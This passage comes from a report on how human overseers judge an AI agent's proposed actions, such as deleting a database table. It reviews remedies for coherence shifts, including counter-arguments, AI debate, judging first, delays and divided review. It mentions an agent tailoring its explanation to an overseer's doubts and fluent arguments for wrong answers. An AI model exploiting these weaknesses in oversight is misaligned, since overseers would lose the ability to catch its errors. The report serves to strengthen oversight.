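An overseer usually reads only the case for approval. An organisation could add the case against by asking the overseer to argue against the AI's answer, having the model write both cases, or having a second model argue against the first. In theory, any of these should weaken a coherence shift if the overseer considers the opposing case early enough.

### Why timing matters

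In Holyoak and Simon's network, a conclusion with a small early lead keeps gaining support. An argument for the other side supports the losing conclusion, and the earlier the argument comes, the smaller the lead it has to overcome.

The small network for the database change shows how quickly the opportunity to present the case against the AI's answer can pass. The network settled on approval after the overseer found one of the agent's claims slightly convincing. Suppose the overseer also reads an argument that last night's backup will not restore, and finds it convincing enough to give that claim an activation of .50.

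| When the overseer reads the argument | Lead of "approve" over "reject" at that point | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first cycle | 0 | Reject |
| After cycle 5 | .07 | Reject |
| After cycle 10 | .26 | Approve |

If the argument arrives after cycle 10, it makes no lasting difference. Approval still ends at .87, and the claim that the backup will not restore falls from .50 to -.77, so the overseer firmly disbelieves a warning that had seemed fairly convincing.

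Nobody knows how many cycles correspond to a minute of reading. But in the Quest experiments, most of the shift had happened by the time students finished reading the case, so a warning beside the "approve" button may come too late.

If the table really were unused and the backup sound, however, the same argument after cycle 5 would cause a needless rejection.

### Considering the opposite

The simplest way to introduce the other side is to ask people to think of it themselves. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected participants' bias more in both experiments, one where they assessed new evidence on a social issue and one where they tested an impression of someone's personality.

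The instruction to be fair put more pressure on participants to give the answers the researchers wanted, so a wish to please is unlikely to explain the result. A better explanation is that people who have re-rated the evidence without noticing already think they are being fair. Telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, whereas asking what would be true if they were wrong gives them a new task.

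Lord and colleagues also changed the materials to make the opposite possibility stand out, without telling people to look for it. An interface that shows the case against the AI's answer would work in much the same way.

The method can also help people give up a belief after they learn that the evidence for it was wrong. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015), a dissertation on coherence shifts in legal decisions, describes research in which people were told that risk-takers make the best firefighters. They still believed this after hearing it was untrue, because they had already thought of reasons it would be true. People who had also considered why cautious firefighters might be better accepted the correction. An overseer who has thought about why the backup might fail may likewise find it easier to reject the agent's explanation after learning that it contains a mistake.

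Experts can benefit too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor had less effect on experts who listed arguments against it. They think this is because an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and listing objections brings back some that don't.

Merely asking people for reasons is less dependable. Zenker (2016) reports that a technique based on giving reasons slightly reduced bias among Swedish professional judges but had a negative effect among 372 lay judges. An overseer who has to justify an approval may collect only reasons for approving.

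### Jurors who argue the other side

*A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004), a law review article, argues that several legal doctrines rest on mistaken ideas about how people think, and that understanding coherence shifts makes it possible to design trial procedures that reduce error. According to Carbone, Simon tested one such procedure by asking participants, near the end of the case but before their final decision, to consider that the other side might be right. This cut coherence shifts by about half. Simon noted that the shifts were not always large to begin with, which made a reduction hard to observe.

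The claim that a short instruction can halve the shift is not safe to rely on, because Simon withdrew it in 2012, according to Feeney's 2018 thesis, *The effect of timing of DNA and judicial instruction on coherence-shifts*. The thesis also reports that nobody had found an effective way to reduce coherence shifts in jurors. Outside the courtroom, attempts to make people look for evidence against their own hypothesis had mostly failed, and some had done harm.

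Carbone ran a more demanding test with 306 students, who judged a murder case loosely based on a real one. Each student read three pieces of evidence for the prosecution and three for the defence. The researchers randomly varied which side each piece favoured, so a witness might identify the defendant in one version and someone else in another. Some students also had to play devil's advocate. After each piece of evidence, they imagined being the opposing lawyer and wrote down its flaws and any other explanations for it.

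The students took the task seriously, raising more than seven points each on average. Yet their final ratings were no less one-sided. On a scale from -7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt), the average ratings of the six pieces were:

| Final verdict | Without devil's advocate | With devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Not guilty | -1.17 | -1.71 |

The gap between the two groups was 2.89 points without the exercise and 3.76 with it. That increase could easily be due to chance (p = .09), but the exercise showed no sign of narrowing the gap. Students who pointed out many flaws gave ratings about as one-sided as those who pointed out few.

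The wording of the instruction may explain the failure. Simon asked people to imagine that the other verdict was right, which adds support to the losing conclusion. Carbone's students looked for flaws in every piece of evidence, including the pieces that favoured the losing side. In network terms, this weakens both conclusions and leaves the gap between them roughly the same. An overseer who lists weaknesses in the test results, the log entry and the backup record has not yet considered that a program might still need the table. It would probably be better to ask "What would I expect to see if this table were still in use?" than "What is wrong with each piece of evidence?"

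The exercise may have had one benefit, which was to make the order of the evidence matter less. Among students with no special instructions, 52% convicted when the defence's evidence came first and 27% when it came last. The order made no reliable difference among students who played devil's advocate, but the same was true of students who only expected to justify their verdict, so arguing the other side may not be what removed the effect. The result from the uninstructed group still matters to designers, because whichever case an interface shows last may gain an advantage.

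Two smaller results suggest that an early challenge is better. In another of Carbone's experiments, jurors who acquitted showed slightly smaller shifts if they read the defence's case straight after the prosecution's instead of after a delay, though this too could be chance (p = .09). Feeney gave 257 mock jurors a judge's instruction about DNA evidence, either before or after the trial, and asked them to list three reasons why DNA might not indicate guilt. Those who did this before the trial understood the DNA evidence better and rated the prosecution's DNA evidence lower. Every participant received the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how either timing compares with no instruction.

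### Evidence for each option, without a recommendation

An AI system could save people the effort of writing counter-arguments by supplying them. The dual explanation that Palod and colleagues tested does this while still showing the model's answer, and people who saw it accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical design called "evaluative AI", which gives no recommendation. It offers evidence for and against each option, and the person chooses which options to explore.

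Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that people used to decide whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They assigned participants at random to one of three displays:

- the model's prediction, with the evidence for and against it;
- the same evidence, with the prediction hidden;
- the evidence for and against all three price ranges, with the prediction hidden.

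The system calculates how strongly a fact *x* supports a hypothesis *h* by comparing how likely the fact would be if *h* were true with how likely it would be otherwise:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight of evidence supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a recent log entry is four times as common for tables still in use as for abandoned ones. Its weight for "safe to delete" is log(1/4), or about -1.39. If passing all the tests is twice as common for abandoned tables, that adds log 2, or about .69. The total is about -.69, so the two facts together halve the odds that deletion is safe. Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent, which Le and colleagues' model assumes.

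People made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for every price range than with either of the other displays. They followed the model's mistakes less often than people who saw its prediction, but missed slightly more of its correct answers. Their written comments suggested that they concentrated on the evidence, while the other groups drew more on their own knowledge of houses. Concentrating on the evidence may help an overseer who lacks expertise, but less so if that evidence is incomplete.

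If every option starts out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight, so anyone who adds up the evidence can work out the hidden recommendation. The benefit probably comes from seeing the alternatives, or from having to do the adding.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did not find the same benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. They received £3, plus up to £6 for accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the income was above the median and 0 if it was not:

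$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores .25, and an estimate of 80% scores .04 if the income was above the median and .64 if it was not.

Kornowicz assigned participants at random to five groups. One had no help, one saw a recommendation, one saw evidence for and against, and one saw both the recommendation and the evidence. The fifth used the evaluative design, in which one button revealed the evidence for a high income and another revealed the evidence against it. The evaluative design did not significantly improve decisions. People engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think in much the same way as users of ordinary AI advice.

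The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz's evaluative group had to click for it. The income task had 20 facts to weigh instead of six, and only four cases in which to get used to the system. But Kornowicz's experiment also included people who saw the evidence without clicking, and the overall conclusion was still that engagement was superficial. Le and colleagues found that evidence for every option beat two other displays, but they did not compare it with working without AI.

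Later work has not settled the matter. Benk and Miller's results suggest that leaving out the recommendation may stop a system from pushing people towards its answer but not improve their judgement.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either of them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

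*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) describes an early test in which people answered questions about a long text they had not fully read. They saw one human-written argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts from the text did.

Experiments that let the two sides answer each other had better results. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who had read a text the judge could not see (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024).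 Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting one (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025).

These are some of the best results for any method of presenting the other side. But in the two reading experiments, the answer lay in a text that the debaters could quote, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine. In the database case, the opposing agent could provide similarly checkable evidence if it could search the shop's code and point to the line where the tax report reads the table. Without access to the code, it could only offer a different interpretation of the log entry. The experiments also measured whether judges reached the right answer, not how they rated each piece of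 evidence, so debate might work by supplying new facts without reducing coherence shifts.

Courts have much longer experience of letting one side attack the other's account, and their experience is not entirely reassuring. *More Problems with Criminal Trials* (Simon, 2012) reviews research on cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness. A witness who withstands the questioning can seem more reliable than before. Honest witnesses can also give way, and in one study almost three-quarters of them changed their answer on at least one of four facts critical to the case. Similarly, an AI debater that attacks every claim skilfully might discredit a correct answer, while a weak attack might make a wrong answer seem to have passed a test.

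### When the other side makes things worse

A language model can argue for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, as Kim and colleagues' test explanations showed. If an agent correctly proposes to delete an unused table, its case against deleting it will support the wrong decision. The more fluent that case is, the more likely it is to cause a coherence shift towards that decision.

Even a weak counter-case can mislead overseers. Showing it at the same length as the case for the AI's answer makes the question look evenly balanced, when the model may be right 19 times out of 20. This matters most when the system is reliable. Suppose overseers review 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are right, and adding a counter-case raises their rejection rate by 20 percentage points for wrong proposals and 5 points for right ones. They would then reject 10 more wrong proposals and about 48 more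 right ones.

| Share of proposals that are right | Extra wrong proposals rejected | Extra right proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 90% | 20 | 45 |
| 98% | 4 | 49 |

A display can look excellent in an experiment where half the AI's answers are wrong. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same display would lead overseers to reject about 12 good proposals for each mistake they catch. That could still be worthwhile when the AI proposes deleting customer records, but not when it proposes renaming a file. Weights of evidence reduce the problem because they show which side is stronger. Ordinary prose rarely shows this, and a model that wrote "the case against is weak" would be making a recommendation again.

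Reading a second case also takes time. If it added 20 seconds to each decision, about as much as Benk and Miller's evidence tools did, 200 approval requests a day would take more than an hour longer. Overseers who already approve requests without much attention would probably skim the counter-case or, like many of Kornowicz's participants, hardly use it. An organisation that then recorded "overseer saw both sides" would overestimate how carefully the requests had been checked. It makes more sense to show counter-cases only for actions that are hard to undo.

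Hearing both sides does not prevent coherence shifts, as the Quest experiments showed. An AI counter-case might only change the direction of those shifts. Fewer overseers would approve a bad change, but those who did might still re-rate the evidence as much as before, and those who rejected it might re-rate it in the opposite direction.

Overseers who see the case against the AI's answer might also be more confident in their judgment. In Pennington and Hastie's order experiment, mock jurors were most confident in their verdicts when both sides presented their evidence as a story. An overseer who has read two tidy accounts and chosen one may feel they have examined the question thoroughly, even though both accounts could be wrong.

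In the database case, an agent told to argue against its own proposal would probably mention the untested backup and last year's incident. Both are fair points and might be enough to stop the deletion, but the overseer already knew about them, and neither shows what left the log entry. If nobody has told the agent about the tax report and it has not looked for one, the cause of the error will be missing from both the case for deletion and the case against it.

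## Judging before seeing the explanation, and judging claims separately

An organisation can change when the overseer reads the AI's explanation, or how much of the case one person judges, instead of adding arguments against the AI's answer. The overseer can judge the evidence before reading the explanation, or return to the evidence after a delay. Several people can each judge part of the case, and the system can leave out its recommendation.

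### Recording a judgment first

An overseer who must record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer has to make sense of the evidence alone. This is meant to prevent the first step in the chain, where the overseer adopts the explanation's story. It also leaves a written record of that judgment, which is useful because students in the Quest experiments misremembered their own earlier ratings.

Asking people to judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that interrupt automatic acceptance by making people answer before the AI does or wait for its answer. According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these designs reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made overreliance worse, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes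 earlier studies in which it made people accept fewer AI recommendations, whether right or wrong, and find the system less useful.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. For each classroom scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation from the start, and the third had no AI help. Six of the 12 recommendations were right, and the other six each contained one central error in professional-sounding prose. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

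| Final answers | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both right, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Plan and reason both copied from misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both right, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

After misleading advice, people who had judged first did about as well as those with no AI help, while people who saw the advice first did worse. Judging first improved people's reasons as well as their plans, which suggests that they understood the scenarios differently. But Yan did not ask people to rate individual pieces of evidence, so the experiment can't show whether judging first prevented coherence shifts. Confidence in wrong answers barely differed, averaging 63% among people who judged first and 65% among the others.

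The one-point loss after good advice could easily be chance. A rough calculation from Yan's confidence interval gives a range from a 12-point loss to a 3-point gain. But if the figures in the table held generally, even a one-point loss would mean that judging first caused more errors than it prevented once the AI was right more than about 94% of the time.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from having doctors answer before they saw an AI's analysis. Seventy doctors worked on difficult diagnoses with a customised version of GPT-4. With ordinary reference sources alone, the average score was 75%. With the AI, doctors averaged 85% if they saw its analysis first and 82% if they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the analysis first did reliably better,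 by 8.9 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors it helped, so following it was usually a good idea. Yan's trainees had more to gain from judging first because they received bad advice half the time.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version of judging first that might save an overseer time. In one experiment, 86 people first decided whether two photographs showed the same man, then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. People's final accuracy was 93.2%, not reliably different from their accuracy when the AI's answer appeared beside the photographs.

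This design did not catch mistakes that the person and the AI both made, because there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Counting these cases, people ended up sharing the AI's mistakes in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they always saw its answer. A tool that alerts overseers only to disagreements would likewise give no alert when the overseer and the agent had both overlooked the tax report.

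Changing the reading order may help even when the overseer has not committed to a final judgment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary, and asked for their opinion after each. The summaries and reviews could be favourable or unfavourable, and sometimes conflicted. On a five-point scale, the summary moved opinions about 0.9 points in its direction when people read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

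### When the first judgment becomes the anchor

An overseer who commits to a judgment may then keep it even when a good explanation contradicts it. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered wrongly and then saw the AI's correct answer kept their own 41% of the time. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* covered 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so the resistance was not simply due to confident people being right more often.

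Constraint satisfaction predicts this problem, because an early leaning keeps gaining support whether it came from an agent or from the overseer. Time pressure may make the problem worse. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments in which people with less time were less likely to move away from the first answer, which was an AI prediction in one experiment and their own answer in the other.

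Asking the overseer to rate each piece of evidence separately, instead of giving a verdict, might reduce the risk. The overseer could then rate how worrying the log entry is without having to defend a decision to reject. Some risk would remain, because students in the Quest experiments had already shifted their ratings before anyone asked which way they leaned.

The AI can anchor on the overseer too. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. An agent that can see the overseer's worries might tailor its explanation to them, so the system should hide the overseer's first ratings from the agent until it has finished.

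### Waiting for the shift to fade

Waiting gives a coherence shift time to fade after it has happened. It is meant to reduce the re-rating of evidence, the changes in linked beliefs and the inflated confidence.

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon and colleagues found that shifts in their job-choice experiments faded within a week, and often within minutes. The samples were small, with 28 students followed for a week and 82 over a short delay.

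In the shorter test, students made two choices between job offers, then spent ten minutes on an unrelated task before the last ratings. The shift remained only among students who had picked the better-paid job in the first pair. On a scale from -5 to 5, where negative numbers favoured that job, their average was -0.31 at the start and still -1.19 after the delay.

A ten-minute break would be a simple safeguard, but it may not work for overseers because their situation differs from the students'. Before the last ratings, the researchers told the students that the job offers were no longer available, so the students had no reason to keep thinking about them. Simon and colleagues warn that shifts may last when people keep returning to a decision, as overseers do when an approval is pending. The students were also rating what they wanted, whereas an overseer is judging what is true.

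Simon and colleagues suggest that shifts fade because, in the network model, they consist of temporary activations, while the links between beliefs last longer. An overseer who has learned to connect the log entry with the old billing system may keep that connection overnight, and rereading the agent's explanation could then restore the whole shift. A second look should therefore start with the raw evidence and the overseer's original ratings.

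Even a complete return to the original ratings might not change the decision. Simon and colleagues found that the shifts strengthened people's existing preferences and did not reverse them. An overseer who leaned slightly towards approval at the start would probably still do so the next day, though with less confidence. Their lower confidence might lead them to ask for another check, but it would not tell them about the tax report. The delay also makes the agent wait, and somebody has to return to a case they had put aside.

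### Dividing the claims among several people

A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match. Some forensic laboratories therefore withhold case information that examiners do not need for the comparison. An organisation could similarly have different people rate different claims from an AI explanation, without showing any of them the whole explanation.

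Judging claims separately is meant to stop confidence in one claim from spreading to linked beliefs. In the small network for the database change, trust in the backup grew only because the backup supported the same decision as the story about the log entry. Someone who knows only that a backup finished and that nobody has tried to restore it doesn't know about that decision, so the story can't raise their trust in the backup. None of the experiments described here divided an AI's claims in this way, so the argument rests on theory and the comparison with forensic work.

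The possible benefit of having a different reviewer judge each claim depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose approval requires that no program needs the table and that the backup will restore, and that a reviewer wrongly accepts each claim 30% of the time when it is false. If both claims are false, two reviewers who each judge one claim and err independently will approve the change in 9% of cases. One reviewer whose errors always occur together will approve it in 30%. If only one claim is false and the other is correctly accepted, the change passes in 30% of cases either way, so dividing the work doesn't help.

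Dividing the work takes more people and can hide relevant connections. The log entry and the colleague's comment may have a common cause, so the same person should judge both. Somebody must also combine the ratings, and if that person sees everything, they could undergo a coherence shift. A rule set in advance, such as rejecting the change if either requirement is in doubt, would avoid this. The questions should come from a standing checklist, because questions taken from the agent's explanation would miss anything the agent left out.

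Showing one person the parts of an AI's judgment is a different design, and it can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Seeing the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications alongside its overall verdict made people follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but override wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%).

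The extra verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy.

### Tying each claim to its source

Links to sources are meant to counter the re-rating of evidence by letting an overseer compare the log with the agent's account. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks an AI answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in research papers, and lists claims from the papers that the answer leaves out. In their study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written texts about Mars missions, once with this interface and once with ordinary source highlights.

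| Average | Source highlights | Claim-by-claim interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

People trusted the AI less but did not edit its text more. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An overseer with a long queue of requests may also become more suspicious without doing anything about it.

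The clicks are weak evidence that people check sources. The difference between the interfaces could be due to chance, and a click doesn't show that anyone read what it opened. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through without using the features, so the averages may overstate ordinary use. In Kim and colleagues' larger experiment, most people never opened a source.

Making checks quicker may matter more than adding links. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the exact line of a log would be more likely to meet that condition than a link to the whole file.

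The list of omitted claims is the feature most relevant to the database case, because the agent's explanation leaves out the tax report. The list could help only if the documents searched included the report's code, and automatic extraction makes mistakes. In tests on two existing collections of claims, Martin-Boyle and colleagues' method recovered 62% of the claims in one and 88% in the other.

### Withholding the recommendation

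Leaving out the recommendation, as evaluative AI does, removes the conclusion that might start a coherence shift. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 doctors and other medical staff. In each of 12 simulated cases, participants had under two and a half minutes to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display collected the important findings, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end, 75% of which were right.

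| Comparison | Odds of a right decision | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 times | .33 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with no AI | 1.80 times | .01 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 times | .15 |

Information alone did not significantly improve decisions, while information with a recommendation did. This does not establish that adding the recommendation helped, because the effects of the two kinds of help did not differ significantly.

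The timing makes it even less certain that the recommendations had a strong effect. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, participants moved on before it appeared. Only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after it appeared. Among final answers chosen while the case was still unfolding, before any recommendation was visible, 64% were right in cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in cases with information alone. Later corrections removed some wrong answers from the first group, but 16 corrections are too few to explain most of that gap. Chance or differences between the cases may have contributed.

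The trial therefore gives little reason either to hide recommendations or to insist on them. Hiding them from an overseer is also difficult in practice, because an agent that asks permission to delete a table has already revealed its recommendation. The organisation would have to ask the overseer a neutral question first, such as "Which programs use this table?"

### The database review, redesigned

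The shop could combine several of these remedies for changes that are hard to undo. In the table, "tested" means at least one experiment described here tried the step, though none involved a database change.

| Step | Link it targets | Tested or untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer reads the log and the other evidence before the explanation | Taking the agent's story | Tested with product reviews, where AI summaries had less influence when read second |
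| 2. The overseer rates each piece of evidence and records a leaning | Taking the story and re-rating the evidence | Recording a judgment first: tested, with mixed results. Separate ratings before an AI explanation: untested |
| 3. The system hides these ratings from the agent | Taking a story written to answer the overseer's doubts | Untested |
| 4. One colleague lists every program that reads the table and another tries to restore the backup, without knowing about the deletion | Spread to linked beliefs | Untested |
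| 5. The overseer reads the explanation, with each claim linked to a line of code or a log entry | Re-rating the evidence | Tested with research papers, where trust fell but reliance did not |
| 6. The overseer rates the evidence again and names the new information behind each change | Re-rating the evidence and confidence | Untested |
| 7. The overseer reviews the evidence and the original ratings the next day, before anything is deleted | Confidence | Fading: tested with job preferences. A delayed second look: untested |

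Step 4 would probably catch the mistake. A colleague searching the shop's code for the table's name would find the tax report, and the overseer would reject the change. This ordinary technical check would work even if coherence shifts had no effect on overseers.

The other steps matter more if the search fails, perhaps because the accountants run the report from a spreadsheet outside the shop's code. The overseer's first ratings would then show that the log entry had seemed a reason to stop. To lower that rating after reading the explanation, the overseer would need new information under step 6. The only candidate would be the agent's statement that the old billing system had read the table, and in step 5 the overseer would find that no log entry supports it.

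Seven steps would be far too many for an overseer's routine requests, so the shop would have to reserve them for a few changes. It could also make the deletion easier to undo by renaming the table first and waiting to see whether anything fails. One night would not be long enough, because the tax report runs monthly and last read the table eleven days ago. The next run is almost three weeks away.
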